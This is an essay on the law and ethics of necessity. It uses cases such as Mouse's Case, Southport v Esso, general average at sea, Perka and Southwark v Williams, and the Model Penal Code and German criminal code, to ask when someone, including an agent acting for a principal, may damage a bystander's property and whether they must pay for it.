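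Another defence appeals to luck. The hiker did not cause the blizzard, and luck egalitarians, who think it unjust for people to be worse off through bad luck, might want everyone to share the cost. The same philosopher, now writing as Saba Bazargan-Forward, discusses this argument in *Compensation and Necessity in War* (2026). If nobody else can be made to contribute, a luck egalitarian might divide the cost between the hiker and the cabin owner, who would then still get $400.

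Luck is a better argument for insurance than for leaving the owner unpaid. Coleman accepts that a public scheme like New Zealand's, which compensates accident victims, could remove a victim's claim against the person who injured him. Simons doubts this, particularly where the injurer acted wrongly, because the victim may have other rights against him that government compensation does not satisfy. The hiker did not act wrongly, so if a fund for mountain cabins had already paid the owner in full, it is hard to see why the owner should also collect from the hiker.

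### When rescue was already close

Suppose the hiker burns the furniture on the first evening, not knowing that a rescue team is a few minutes away and would have reached him while he was still in good health even without the fire. He acted reasonably but gained nothing by it.

| Reason for paying | The fire saves his life | Rescuers were already close |
|---|---|---|
| He infringed the owner's right | He pays | He pays |
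| He must return his gain | He pays, if the furniture's value counts as his gain | He owes little or nothing |
| He must repair the harm he did for his own protection | He pays | He pays |
| None (Sugarman's position) | He owes nothing | He owes nothing |

A defender of restitution could say that the hiker gained the use of the chairs, whether or not it did him any good. Weinrib's distinction between normative and factual gains might support this. On that view, the hiker gained normatively because he had something that by right belonged to the owner, even though he was no better off in fact. But if burning another man's chairs is a gain only because they were not his to burn, calling it a gain adds nothing to saying that he destroyed them.

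If the hiker paid only when the fire did him some good, the owner would get nothing exactly when his furniture had burned for no purpose, which seems backwards. Sharpe's case is similar, since his fire also turned out to be unnecessary. If Cope deserved payment at all, he deserved it whether or not the original fire would have reached the shooting.

Keating and Simons also talk about benefits, so they need to explain why the hiker should pay when he received none. They could say that he burned the chairs to protect himself and should pay for them whether or not burning them helped. This seems a reasonable extension of their view, although it focuses on the benefit he sought rather than any he received.

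The reverse case is a hiker who benefits but damages nothing. He finds the cabin unlocked, sits out the blizzard on the floor and leaves everything as it was. Under American law he owes nothing, even though the shelter saved his life. Restitution would seem to require him to pay at least a night's rent. A duty to repair harm gives the right answer in both cases, and so does Coleman's narrower property right, but the simple claim that every infringement has to be paid for does not.

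### The broken arm

In all of these answers, payment is a debt owed after a justified act. Bazargan-Forward argues that payment also affects whether the act was justified.

In the main example, an attacker is about to shoot a woman named Defender. She can save herself only by throwing a bomb, which kills him and breaks the arm of a bystander next to him. She foresees the injury but does not intend it. The attacker ought to pay for the arm, but he is dead. Because Defender has shifted part of the harm from herself to the bystander, the duty to pay becomes hers, but she refuses even though she has the money.

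An act fails the necessity test if the person could have achieved the same protection with less harm. Bazargan-Forward compares throwing the bomb and paying the bystander with throwing the bomb and not paying. Both save Defender's life, but the second leaves the bystander worse off. If Defender does not pay, she fails the test because a less harmful option was available.

But payment also leaves Defender worse off. Suppose, using invented figures, that the broken arm is 10 units of harm and that she can make up for 8 of them by losing 8 units herself.

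| Defender's choice | Harm left with the bystander | Cost to Defender | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Throw the bomb and pay | 2 | 8 | 10 |
| Throw the bomb and refuse to pay | 10 | 0 | 10 |

If all losses count equally, paying and refusing do the same amount of harm. Bazargan-Forward responds that Defender's loss should count for less because Defender owes the money. If each unit of that loss counts for half, paying does 6 units of harm and refusing does 10.

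So the argument depends on the discount, which presupposes a duty to pay. It therefore cannot explain why the hiker owes for the chairs. Bazargan-Forward bases that duty mainly on the infringement theory and partly on fairness. Anyone who agrees with Sugarman will reject the discount and see only a transfer of money from one innocent person to another. If the hiker were poor and the cabin belonged to a millionaire like Putnam, the transfer might even increase the total harm.

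Injuring someone's arm also differs from damaging their chair. In a 2018 article, Simons asks whether the principles that govern emergency damage to property extend at all to deliberate bodily injury. Bazargan-Forward's reasoning about payment does not rely on the injury being bodily, so we can also test it on cases of damaged furniture.

### Can a later refusal change an earlier act?

Bazargan-Forward compares Defender to someone who eats in a restaurant and leaves without paying. Eating there and leaving without paying are each permissible alone, but not together. Similarly, Defender must either refrain from injuring the bystander or compensate him. Until she compensates him or refuses to, there may be no fact about whether throwing the bomb passed the necessity test.

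One objection is that any two acts can be joined in this way. Suppose a man goes to the gym, eats dinner and drives home drunk. The sequence includes something wrong, but that is no reason to criticise the exercise. A critic might likewise say that Defender was right to throw the bomb and wrong to refuse payment. Bazargan-Forward calls this division arbitrary, because somebody else could just as well take the refusal as given and condemn the bomb. Not paying would have been fine if she had not injured anyone.

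The order of events seems to make the division less arbitrary. When Defender threw the bomb, she could still pay later, and she may have intended to. By the time she refused, the arm was broken and paying was all she could do about it. If she changed her mind a year later because she wanted to buy a boat, that would be shabby, but it would hardly show that she should have let the attacker shoot her.

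Bazargan-Forward can accept this, because the paper holds that the specific wrong is the combination, not either half of it. But the paper also holds that once Defender refuses to pay, her earlier act violates the necessity test. It is hard to hold both views. If throwing the bomb was not itself the wrong, the more natural conclusion is that it was permissible and left her with a debt, which she then wrongly refused to pay. The restaurant is also an imperfect comparison. A customer who will not pay ought to go without his dinner, but it is hard to believe that Hal ought to go without insulin, even if he is a miser who will dodge the bill.

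The argument is stronger if Defender has decided in advance not to pay. She is then choosing the more harmful course when she throws the bomb, and we can criticise her for it without waiting a year. An agent can easily be in this position. If he knows that his principal never pays for damage, he knows before he acts that the bystander will bear the whole loss unless someone else can be made to pay.

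Bazargan-Forward even allows other people to use force against Defender beforehand if she has made it clear that she will not pay, nobody will be able to compel her later, and the force is necessary and proportionate. In the paper's example, an attack would do Defender 5 units of harm and an unnecessary defence would do a bystander 1. Others may stop her if the limit on harming a wrongdoer is five times the harm prevented, but not if it is twice. On any sensible limit, Hal's being unlikely to pay for a vial of insulin would not permit Carla to let him die.

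Bazargan-Forward counts a person as failing to compensate only if he is able to pay, so a penniless hiker passes the necessity test without paying. Simons reached a similar result about Hal. The condition "see that someone pays for the loss" in the necessity-and-pay rule should probably also apply only to people able to meet it, at least when a life is at stake.

Bazargan-Forward mainly applies the argument to civilians harmed by American forces and their allies in Iraq, Syria and elsewhere. The United States has made some "condolence payments", but it described them as expressions of sympathy, and most of the civilians harmed in air strikes on Mosul and Raqqa received none. It spent much more on aid projects. In 2019 Congress allocated $10 million for Afghanistan through the US development agency, about 65 times what the Defense Department paid to individuals there. Bazargan-Forward approves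 of the projects but points out that a hospital does not compensate a particular person for the loss of a house. Similarly, the hiker would still be in debt to the cabin owner if he gave $800 to the mountain rescue service.

### What full payment leaves out

Bazargan-Forward gives two reasons why payment is not enough to make harming people acceptable, which is a problem for the take-and-pay rule. One is that money cannot make up for many injuries. A father whose son was killed in an American drone strike in Pakistan did not want compensation. He told an interviewer, "I don't want to sell my son."

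The other reason applies even when payment fully compensates the owner. Suppose the cabin owner would be equally happy with his old table or with $300. A hiker who is in no danger burns the table to cook lunch and leaves $300. The owner is no worse off by his own standards, but the hiker made the exchange without his consent, when it was for the owner to decide.

The hiker in the blizzard takes away the same choice, and his payment does not restore it either. But he would otherwise die, and that is a strong enough reason to justify taking it. Payment covers the owner's financial loss, while the emergency has to justify acting without the owner's consent. This counts against the take-and-pay rule even if everyone always pays in full and on time. Under the necessity-and-pay rule, the owner can still lose his say, but only when the alternative is serious harm to someone.

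Bazargan-Forward considers the worry that regular payments would make governments more willing to harm civilians, but suspects they would make governments less willing, because officials dislike expenses they have to account for. That is plausible when payment is required in addition to a strong justification. Under the take-and-pay rule, payment would be the only condition, so a rich principal could meet it whenever he wanted something enough.

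Simons reports that Coleman contrasts a fishing licence with the punishment for theft. The licence leaves people free to fish if they pay the fee, but nobody thinks that a thief was free to steal as long as he served his sentence. The take-and-pay rule works like the licence, because it leaves the hiker free to take the cabin owner's table if he pays for it.

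## Cargo thrown overboard: Mouse's Case and general average

A ferry barge was carrying 47 people when a storm threatened to sink it off Gravesend, on the Thames. To lighten the barge, passengers threw the cargo into the river, including a casket containing £113. The casket's owner, a passenger named Mouse, sued the man who had thrown it. The case seems to date from 1608, although Sussmann and Christie both give 1609. Wikipedia's *Mouse's case* places it in Michaelmas term of James I's sixth year. That year began in March 1608, and Michaelmas term falls in the autumn.

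Mouse lost because any passenger could lawfully throw the cargo overboard. The evidence showed that they would have drowned if it had stayed aboard. If the ferryman had overloaded the barge, the cargo's owners could have claimed from him. But if the storm alone caused the danger, Sir Edward Coke reported, "everyone ought to bear his loss".

Coke compared the jettison to pulling down a house to stop a fire, and added that preserving a man's life is a public good. That brings the case close to public necessity, which usually carries no duty to pay. But if saving any one life is a public good, the hiker who burned the cabin owner's chairs was also acting for the public, and private necessity would cover little except danger to property.

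Mouse was not a bystander either. His own life was in danger aboard the barge, and he would have lost his casket anyway if it had sunk. The cabin owner, by contrast, would have kept his furniture if the hiker had stayed outside. One can therefore accept that Mouse deserved no compensation from his fellow passenger and still think that the hiker should compensate the cabin owner.

### Oil on a foreshore and a flooded farm

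The tanker case that Mr Justice Devlin tried in 1953 did involve a bystander. According to the case summary *Southport Corporation v Esso Petroleum Co Ltd*, the ship ran aground in an estuary, and her master discharged 400 tons of oil to stop her from breaking her back. The tide carried the oil onto the foreshore. *Southport Corporation v Esso Petroleum*, a note on the appeal, reports that the corporation had to close a marine lake and pay a substantial sum to clean it.

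Devlin accepted the defence of necessity because the crew's lives were in danger. He added that it would fail if the defendant's own negligence had caused the emergency, the same limit that applied to the overloaded barge. The corporation said the master had navigated badly. The shipowners blamed the steering gear, which had failed because of a crack in the stern frame. In 1954 the Court of Appeal found the shipowners liable, with one judge dissenting. Lord Justice Denning agreed that keeping the oil aboard might have cost lives, but asked how the tanker had come to be aground.

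The House of Lords decided for the shipowners in 1955. The Lloyd's Law Reports headnote to *Southport Corporation v. Esso Petroleum Company, Ltd* (1955) lists, among the issues, whether the owners had to disprove negligence. Nobody knew what had cracked the frame, and the corporation had complained only about the master, not the condition of the ship.

Christie's claim that the Lords "unequivocally reaffirmed" the rule in Mouse's Case is too strong because, as Sussmann notes, they decided the case on negligence alone. Devlin's judgment at the trial is better evidence for Christie, since Devlin awarded the corporation nothing even though it had no part in the voyage and had not caused the danger.

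Christie also relies on the California Supreme Court's *Newcomb v. Tisdale* (1881), the levee case with two dissenting judges. In December 1879 the Sacramento River was higher than anyone had known it. People from the east side crossed over and cut a levee that blocked Wilkin's Slough, a natural outlet on the west side. The slough filled and flooded the plaintiffs' crops. The trial judge told the jury that if the levee followed plans reported to the county, the defendants had no right to cut it without the owners' consent. The jury awarded $1,000.

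Four judges ordered a new trial, because the defendants had evidence of an urgent need to save life and property and the trial judge had in effect told the jury to ignore it. The majority left the landowners' compensation to another jury, although Christie says they denied it. Their order does support his reading indirectly, because the plaintiffs were suing for money. If the defendants had to pay even in an emergency, the trial judge's mistake would have made no difference.

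But the defendants had pleaded that the flood threatened a "public calamity" over miles of country, so the majority may have had public necessity in mind. Justice Myrick, dissenting in the California Supreme Court, did not think lives were at stake. He wrote that if the defendants could cross a turbulent river in a great flood, they could doubtless have brought their families across as well.

### How many cases require payment?

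Sections 197 and 263 of the *Restatement* require payment even when the danger is to life, but according to Christie the drafters cited no case in which a court had awarded compensation for property destroyed to save a life. Justice O'Brien wrote in *Vincent* that a starving man who takes food must pay for it when he can. But that was a remark in a case about a ship, and nothing in the judgments suggests that her crew were in danger. The drafters cited Mouse's Case for section 263, but although it supports the permission to act, it contradicts the duty to pay.

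The drafters also cited *Gilbert v. Stone*, an English case from 1648. The defendant had gone onto the plaintiff's land and taken his horse because twelve armed men had threatened to kill him if he did not. The court held him liable. The drafters thought this was consistent with an incomplete privilege, but Christie points out that the court also allowed damages for the entry, though there was no sign that it had harmed the land. A man with a privilege to enter would not have owed damages for a harmless entry. The case shows someone paying for what he took to save his life, though the court apparently thought he should not have taken it.

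In 1974, after both *Restatements* had appeared, a Texas court decided *Ruiz v. Forman*. A driver had swerved to avoid an oncoming truck and done $270 of damage on the plaintiff's land. The court relied on section 197 of the *Restatement* and held that he had to pay. Christie finds it amusing that the one case clearly supporting the *Restatement* cites no other authority. Texas law at the time made people liable for entering land by accident, so the driver would have lost anyway.

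Christie's reading of the existing case law is therefore the stronger one, at least in England and the United States. But there are very few cases from almost four centuries, and only Devlin's judgment clearly leaves a bystander unpaid after someone has damaged his property to save lives. *Ruiz* clearly requires payment, but the sum was small and the decision rested on two grounds. A judge who thought the hiker should pay for the chairs would have few precedents to overrule.

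Christie also argues that a duty to pay would be dangerous, because an airline pilot making a forced landing might avoid a field of valuable flower beds and choose rockier ground nearby. Christie thinks the pilot should not consider the value of the flowers, which is surely right. But it is hard to imagine a pilot choosing the rocks to save the airline the price of some flowers, especially with his own life at risk. The airline can also insure against such claims, and it has more reason than the flower grower to think about forced landings.

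Christie accepts that someone who destroys property to save a life may owe the owner something morally, even without a legal duty. He thinks what is owed depends on the circumstances and the local culture. It might be more than the property was worth, or only thanks, and a much richer owner might find an offer of money insulting. This is sensible advice for a hiker writing to a cabin owner, but less useful to an agent who needs to know beforehand whether his principal will have to pay.

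### Sharing a loss at sea

The law treated merchants who sent goods by sea better than it treated Mouse. Under general average, when a ship's master deliberately sacrifices some property to save the rest, all the owners share the loss. In the US Supreme Court's *Ralli v. Troop* (1895), Justice Gray traced the rule to the law of Rhodes, which survives in the Roman emperor Justinian's collection of legal writings. Under that law, if the crew threw goods overboard to lighten a ship, everyone had to help replace what one owner had given up for the benefit of all.

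Suppose a ship worth $600,000 is carrying cargo worth $300,000 for A and cargo worth $100,000 for B. In a storm the master throws all of B's cargo overboard, and the ship and A's cargo arrive undamaged. The rate of contribution is:

value sacrificed ÷ total value of ship and cargo, including what the master sacrificed

This gives $100,000 ÷ $1,000,000, or 10 per cent, and each owner bears that percentage of the value of his own property.

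| Owner | Value at stake | Share of the loss | Payment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shipowner | $600,000 | $60,000 | Pays $60,000 |
| A | $300,000 | $30,000 | Pays $30,000 |
| B | $100,000 | $10,000 | Receives $90,000 |
| Total | $1,000,000 | $100,000 | |

B bears $10,000 because the *York-Antwerp Rules 2016* (2016) require the total to include his lost cargo. Without it, the shipowner and A would pay the whole $100,000, at about 11.1 per cent, and B would be the only owner to lose nothing. Owners would then hope that the master picked their goods. With B's cargo included, every owner loses 10 per cent no matter whose goods are thrown overboard, as long as those goods are worth $100,000. Owners then have no reason to argue about whose goods to throw, and they all want the master to throw as little as possible.

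If each owner had to bear his own loss, as Mouse did, a master who cared only about the shipowner would throw away any amount of cargo before cutting down a mast. Sussmann cites Mouse's Case to show that English law did not require contribution for goods jettisoned on a river. Christie says that if this happened today in waters under American admiralty law, the owners of the barge and all the cargo would share the loss. The passengers would still owe nothing for having their lives saved.

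The York-Antwerp Rules are standard terms for these calculations. According to West P&I's *General Average* (2016), the Comité Maritime International, a maritime law organisation, adopted the current version in New York in May 2016. The UK P&I Club, which insures shipowners, recommends that its members include the Rules in their shipping contracts.

Under the *York-Antwerp Rules 2016*, B can claim contribution only if someone intentionally and reasonably made an extraordinary sacrifice to preserve the property on the voyage from a common danger. He has no claim if a wave washed his cargo off the deck, or if the ship was carrying the jettisoned cargo contrary to the custom of the trade. He must prove that his loss qualifies. A must contribute even if the shipowner's fault caused the danger, but he keeps any claim he has against the shipowner for that fault.

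The sacrifice also has to work. Gray quotes earlier judges who made success a condition, and under the *York-Antwerp Rules 2016* the owners contribute according to what their property is worth when the voyage ends. If the ship sinks the next day with A's cargo aboard, B gets nothing. General average thus resembles the restitution theory of the hiker's debt, since the owners pay only out of what the sacrifice saved. This limit is easier to accept here than in the cabin case, because if the ship sinks anyway, B is no worse off than the others.

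### The master as everyone's agent

The shipowner employs the master, but judges whom Gray quotes in the US Supreme Court say that in an emergency the master becomes B's agent too, which entitles him to throw B's goods into the sea. Sir William Scott, an English admiralty judge, said that the master is ordinarily "a stranger to the cargo" except for keeping it safe and carrying it, but that the law forces the role of agent on him in a sudden and unforeseen emergency. Lord Justice Bowen described the master as the cargo owner's "agent of necessity", who makes the sacrifice on the understanding that the other owners will indemnify the cargo owner.

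The master destroys B's cargo on B's behalf, odd as that sounds. If he had done nothing, B would probably have lost the whole $100,000 along with the ship, and now B loses $10,000. The dock owners at Duluth got no such benefit from what the crew of the Reynolds did.

When merchants sailed with their goods, the law required their consent to a jettison, although Gray says the captain had the final word even then. As voyages grew longer, merchants stayed at home and could no longer be consulted. The US Supreme Court had held in an earlier case that the captain must decide with due deliberation, skill and an honest intent to do his duty, and without "unreasonable timidity", but does not have to be infallible. If he fails to use reasonable skill, judgment and courage, both he and the shipowner are liable to the owner of the goods.

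The master also has to account for what he did. Traditionally, when the ship reached port, he and some of the crew swore that they had jettisoned the goods solely for the safety of the ship and cargo. The shipowner, or the master acting for him, then has to arrange for someone to work out each party's share of the loss. B has a lien on the surviving property, including the ship and A's cargo, so he does not have to rely on the goodwill of people who are now safely ashore. These protections are useful to someone whose agent has just thrown away his property, and the ordinary law of necessity does not give a cabin owner as much.

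### Why the rule stops at the dock

In *Ralli v. Troop*, cargo caught fire in the hold of a ship moored in port. The port authorities took charge and scuttled the ship to put out the fire. The US Supreme Court held that this was not a general average loss, because neither the master nor anyone else in command of the ship had ordered it. The officials may have made the right decision, but they did not represent the owners of the ship and cargo.

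Gray relied on a case about two schooners, the Wyvern and the John Perkins, caught in a field of ice. Everyone had escaped to the shore except Nickerson, who stayed on the Wyvern. When the John Perkins drifted towards him, he cut the Wyvern's anchor cable. This saved both vessels, but the Wyvern lost her cable and anchor, and her side wanted the John Perkins to contribute. Justice Curtis admitted that the claim was about as fair as claims under the law of Rhodes, but he refused it because a master cannot "judge and act for mere strangers" who have not put their property in his care.

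A contract can make strangers partners in a voyage. Two American judges once disagreed about whether general average applied when a tug abandoned the barges it was towing to save itself. One thought it applied only between a ship and her cargo, while the other thought the towing contract had joined the tug and barges in one undertaking. The *York-Antwerp Rules 2016* now treat commercial vessels as sharing a common adventure when one tows another, so the owners share the loss if the crew cut a barge loose for safety.

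A dock owner has not joined the voyage in this way, even if he does business with the ship. Gray says that general average does not extend to property on land, which leaves open whether the dock owner should get full payment or none. Gray cites the Roman jurist Labeo, who considered a ship that the wind had driven into another ship's anchor cables. Labeo allowed no claim against the sailors for cutting the cables if they had no other way to free their ship. O'Brien thought that a crew who took a cable lying on the dock would have to pay for it.

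The reasons for sharing losses at sea give some support to O'Brien. B's cargo was in the same danger as everything else on the ship, so the jettison left him better off than doing nothing would have, but the dock would have been unharmed if the Reynolds had cast off. In the earlier example of the severe storm, a ship worth $50,000 did $500 of damage. With full payment, the shipowner bears all of that. If the dock was also worth $50,000 and its owner had to contribute as B does, the dock owner would bear $250 of the cost of saving somebody else's ship.

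A ship's master can follow something close to the net-benefit rule because the owners all joined the voyage on terms that let him choose what to sacrifice and require them to share the loss. He has no such authority to sacrifice the property of people ashore, however much that would save.

A bystander can nevertheless end up worse off than the people involved in the voyage. Suppose that the oil in the Southport tanker had belonged to another company and that the *York-Antwerp Rules 2016* had applied. The company could probably have made the shipowner and the owners of the remaining oil share the loss of the 400 tons, and so recovered much of its value. But the Rules exclude damage from escaping pollutants, and on Devlin's ruling the corporation had no claim against the shipowners either, so the town would have paid to clean the oil off the foreshore.

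## Smugglers driven ashore and homeless squatters: what counts as necessity

When the danger is less obvious than the storm at Duluth, a court has to decide whether it counts as necessity. The court asks whether the danger was imminent, whether there was a lawful way out, whether the harm done was proportionate, and whether the person had caused the danger himself.

In the Supreme Court of Canada's *R. v. Perka, Nelson, Hines and Johnson* (1984), better known as *Perka v. The Queen*, a hired crew was shipping marijuana from Colombia to Alaska. The ship had mechanical trouble, and in bad weather the crew made for the Canadian coast, where the ship ran aground. The captain feared it would capsize and ordered the cargo ashore. The authorities seized the marijuana and charged the smugglers with importing it and possessing it for trafficking. The smugglers pleaded necessity, saying they had never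 planned to bring the drugs into Canada, and a jury acquitted them. The British Columbia Court of Appeal ordered a new trial, and the Supreme Court upheld that order.

In the English case, *Southwark London Borough Council v Williams* (1971), homeless families moved into empty houses that belonged to a London council. According to Case Judgments' *Southwark LBC v Williams*, a squatters' association helped them get in, and the houses were awaiting redevelopment. The families pleaded necessity, but the Court of Appeal ordered them out.

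The judges in the smuggling and squatting cases had to explain what necessity requires, and did so in more detail than the judges in the dock cases. Neither case involves an ordinary bystander, though, because the smugglers damaged nobody's property and the squatters took houses that a public body was not using.

### Imminent danger

Lord Denning's judgment, in an extract on a University of Western Ontario website, accepts that people may encroach on private property in "great and imminent danger, in order to preserve life". He cited Mouse's Case, though he mistook Mouse for the man who threw the casket. The homeless families were in real need, but the court considered their peril "an obstinate and longstanding state of affairs" rather than an immediate threat. The smugglers in *Perka* had a stronger claim. Justice Dickson, writing for the majority, limited the defence to "clear and imminent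 peril", and a damaged ship that may capsize in bad weather seems to qualify.

Speed matters partly because a slow danger leaves time for somebody else to decide. A winter without a home may harm a family more than a bad night harms a ship's crew, but the Court of Appeal thought political bodies should decide how the empty houses were used. Denning also feared that people would imagine or invent a need in order to get into a house, and that each would claim a greater need than the next.

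Denning went further than these reasons require. He said that English law convicts a starving man who enters a house and takes food to stay alive. Starvation can be as imminent as a shipwreck, and O'Brien assumed in *Vincent* that such a man could take the food and pay later. Berger (2002), in *A Choice Among Values*, argues that someone close to starving in the woods acts lawfully if he takes a can of food from an abandoned shack. Denning accepted the jettison in Mouse's Case, so his objection to the starving man can only be that hunger is common and judges cannot easily check it. That worry hardly applies to one man in the woods, though it may be sensible in a city full of hungry people.

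Imminence can also be too strict a test. Suppose a ship with a slow leak will sink in two days, and the only harbour it can reach is the one it is passing this afternoon. The captain has to act now even though the sinking is not imminent. The American Law Institute's *Model Penal Code* (1985), a model criminal statute that influenced the codes of 34 American states, leaves the word "imminent" out of its necessity provision. A captain who believed he had to enter the harbour that afternoon could rely on that provision. The Hawaii State Legislature's *Choice of evils* restores the word, so a Hawaii court would have to interpret "imminent" broadly to help him.

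### No lawful alternative

The smugglers faced a new trial partly because the trial judge had not asked the jury, as he should have, to consider whether the smugglers had any reasonable legal alternative to what they did.

Necessity might excuse the crew for coming ashore but not for bringing the marijuana with them. According to the court's headnote, the captain unloaded it because he feared that the ship would capsize. According to Quimbee's *Perka v. The Queen*, the crew removed it to protect it. If unloading helped to keep the ship upright, it was much like throwing cargo off Mouse's barge. If the crew only wanted to save the cargo, they could have gone ashore without it. An agent that has to interrupt its job in an emergency should likewise check whether the danger also justifies finishing the job, because it may not.

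Denning thought the squatters had an alternative, since they could appeal to the council or, if need be, to the Minister. He trusted that "the charitable and the good" would relieve their distress, and he was sure the council would do all it could. The families may have been less convinced, since the council was evicting them. Under the Canadian test, an alternative counts only if it is reasonable, and an appeal with little chance of success probably would not be.

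Unlike a freezing hiker, most agents can ask the owner for permission, or tell the principal that they can't do the job without damaging someone else's property. They should be slow to conclude that they have no choice before trying both.

### Proportionality in two criminal codes

Dickson also required the harm done to be less than the harm avoided. He had in mind the legal scholar George Fletcher's example of a man threatened with a broken finger unless he blows up a city. The man is under real pressure, but he has no defence. The smugglers could easily pass this test if their lives were in danger, since they only brought ashore a cargo that the authorities then seized.

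The Southwark families might have passed it too. The houses were empty, and a roof was probably worth more to a homeless family than vacant possession was to the council. The families lost because they failed the other conditions, which the net-benefit rule lacks. That rule would probably have let them stay, along with anyone else who could make better use of an empty house than its owner.

Section 3.02 of the American Law Institute's code sets out the defence as follows:

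- The person must believe that his conduct is necessary to avoid "a harm or evil to himself or to another". An agent can therefore act to protect his principal.
- The harm he is trying to avoid must be greater than the harm that the law he breaks is meant to prevent. A textbook chapter, also called *Model Penal Code*, explains that the judge or jury decides this, not the person who acted.
- Neither the code nor the law he breaks may already contain exceptions or defences for that specific situation.
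- It must not otherwise be plain that the legislature meant to rule the defence out.
- If he was reckless or negligent in creating the situation, or in judging that he had to act, he loses the defence against any charge for which recklessness or negligence is enough.

Section 3.01 leaves civil claims untouched, so a person with a good defence to a criminal charge may still owe the owner money.

Section 34 of the German Criminal Code has a similar structure. In the English translation from juris, a German legal information service, these are its parts:

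- There must be a present danger to "life, limb, liberty, honour, property or another legal interest".
- There must be no other way to avert it.
- The person must act to avert the danger from himself or from someone else.
- A court weighs the conflicting interests, considering what they are and how much danger each is in. The protected interest must substantially outweigh the one that the person interferes with.
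- The act must be an "adequate means" of averting the danger.

A person who meets these conditions has not acted unlawfully.

The two codes differ most in how much good the act must do. Suppose that a fire will certainly destroy $10,000 worth of a principal's goods unless his agent destroys a bystander's property, and that only the money matters.

| Bystander's loss | Net saving | Model Penal Code: "greater" | German code: "substantially outweighs" |
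|---|---|---|---|
| $500 | $9,500 | Passes | Very probably passes |
| $5,000 | $5,000 | Passes | Unclear |
| $9,000 | $1,000 | Passes | Very probably fails |
| $10,000 | $0 | Fails | Fails |

The German code gives no ratio, so nobody can tell from it where the line falls. Devlin doubted that a court could be asked the question that the $5,000 row states in dollars.

A wide margin is useful when the agent's estimates are poor. If the goods were worth only $8,000, destroying $9,000 of the bystander's property leaves the two owners $1,000 worse off between them, while destroying $500 still saves $7,500. An agent is likely to overrate what his principal stands to lose, and the bystander is usually not there to correct him, so the German standard is safer to give an agent. Delaware's standard comes close to it. According to PocketLaw's *Justification*, the need to avoid the injury must "clearly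 outweigh" the need to avoid the harm that the broken law is meant to prevent.

The odds of harm also matter. If the fire has only an even chance of reaching the goods, the expected loss is $5,000. Destroying $5,000 of the bystander's property would fail even the American test if the court weighed expected losses. The German code requires courts to consider the degree of danger, while section 3.02 does not mention it.

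### Danger of one's own making

In *Perka*, the Supreme Court of Canada held that smugglers could plead necessity, rejecting the prosecution's argument that they could not because they were engaged in crime. The voyage was not illegal under Canadian law when the emergency arose, and the smugglers could have raised the defence even if it had been.

But breaking the law is not the same as causing the danger, and nothing suggests that the ship broke down because it was carrying marijuana. Dickson accepted that what a person did earlier can defeat the defence if it shows that he was not really forced to act. A crew who set out in a ship they knew could not reach Alaska would have found it much harder to argue that the weather left them no choice.

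Berger quotes Lord Macaulay, who explained in his notes on a draft penal code for India why earlier conduct should count. The threat of punishment can't stop a man from giving in to the fear of death, he argued, but it may stop him from getting into a position where he will have to.

Legislators disagree about whether a person can claim necessity when the emergency was his own fault. Delaware allows the defence only if the situation arose "through no fault of the defendant". The Model Penal Code and the Maine Legislature's *Competing Harms* withhold it from a person at fault only for crimes that can be committed recklessly or negligently. If a careless camper starts a fire, sees it heading for a village and burns a neighbour's field to stop it, he apparently has no justification in Delaware for burning the field. Under the Model Penal Code he has one if the charge requires him to have acted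 on purpose, but not if negligence is enough.

The Model Penal Code seems better on this point. Once the fire is moving, everyone should want the camper to burn the field, and a law that makes this a crime gives him a reason to run away instead. His carelessness is a good reason to make him pay for the field.

The German code mentions fault in section 35 but not in section 34. Section 35 excuses people who commit an unlawful act under a threat to life, limb or liberty, but someone who caused the danger may have to accept it and lose the excuse. This division makes sense, because whether the camper should burn the field depends on the field and the village, but how the fire started may affect how far to forgive him.

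### Necessity as an excuse

Dickson held that necessity in Canadian criminal law is an excuse and not a justification. *Necessity as a Justification* (Galloway, 1986) sets out Dickson's reasons. Parliament had not recognised necessity as a justification, and Dickson did not think judges should second-guess the policies behind criminal laws. He also thought that no legal system could entitle people to break a law because, in their own view, it conflicted with some higher value.

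An excuse avoids both problems because the court does not have to approve of what the person did. Dickson's example in *Perka v The Queen* was a freezing alpinist who, like the hiker, breaks into a cabin. The alpinist could physically have stayed outside, but in Dickson's words his choice was "remorselessly compelled by normal human instincts". Dickson concluded that such an act is wrong, but that it would be unjust to punish someone who had no other reasonable choice.

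A defendant therefore has to persuade the court that he could not realistically have done anything else, and arguing that he did the right thing does not help him much. Alexi's *What is the test for determining whether an emergency is an emergency* reproduces five questions that a British Columbia court later drew from *Perka*. One is whether society would reasonably expect the average person to withstand the danger.

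Galloway thinks this puts the emphasis in the wrong place. People resist their instincts all the time, and we acquit the alpinist because we see nothing wrong with what he did. The theory is even harder to apply if he breaks in to fetch help for somebody else. Dickson meant to cover acts of altruism, but it seems odd to praise a rescuer if instinct compels him. According to Galloway, Dickson himself seemed to say that a good Samaritan who speeds to hospital with an accident victim is justified.

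Galloway also sees a conflict between Dickson's conditions. If the person could not have obeyed the law, it is strange to ask whether obeying it would have been worse. Suppose the man in Fletcher's example faces unbearable torture instead of a broken finger. He may eventually be unable to hold out, and we might not blame him, but he still fails the proportionality test because a city is worth more than his relief from pain. Section 35 of the German code can be more lenient, because it does not require the interest he protects to outweigh the one he harms.

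An excuse is of little use to an agent. Section 35 covers only people who act to protect themselves, a relative or someone close to them, and it does not cover danger to property. An employee who damages a neighbour's fence to save his employer's warehouse must show under section 34 that the damage was justified. In Canada he would have to say that an overwhelming instinct drove him to protect the stock. An agent would do better to argue that the act was justified, a possibility Justice Wilson left open for some necessary acts in her separate opinion in *Perka*.

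Galloway's account of justification doesn't transfer easily to agents either. He argues that people who have their own lives to lead may sometimes give their own interests more weight than an impartial observer would. This is plausible for the alpinist but much less so for an employee with a warehouse full of someone else's goods, who is probably justified only if the balance of interests clearly favours him.

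### A courier and a field of barley

A courier is carrying display panels to a trade fair. The road is blocked, and if the panels arrive after nine o'clock his principal will lose a $5,000 booking. He could get there in time by driving across a farmer's barley, which would do $300 of damage.

The shortcut avoids a $5,000 loss and costs the farmer $300, so the net-benefit rule allows it. The take-and-pay rule also allows it, as long as someone pays the farmer $300. Even section 3.02, read literally, might seem to allow it, because the $5,000 loss is a harm of some kind and is greater than the farmer's.

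But a court would probably not accept this as necessity. Late deliveries and lost bookings are ordinary business risks, which people deal with through contracts, insurance and leaving earlier. The courier also has the lawful alternative of being late, which society expects the average person to put up with. If homeless families could not use empty houses, a courier can hardly claim a field because his principal might lose a booking. The same goes for an agent who will otherwise fail to complete an assignment, since failure may be embarrassing and expensive but does not in itself endanger anyone.

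The case is different if he is carrying medicine for a patient who will die without it by nine. The deadline is the same, but now a life is at stake, so he may cross the field if he has no other way to get there in time.

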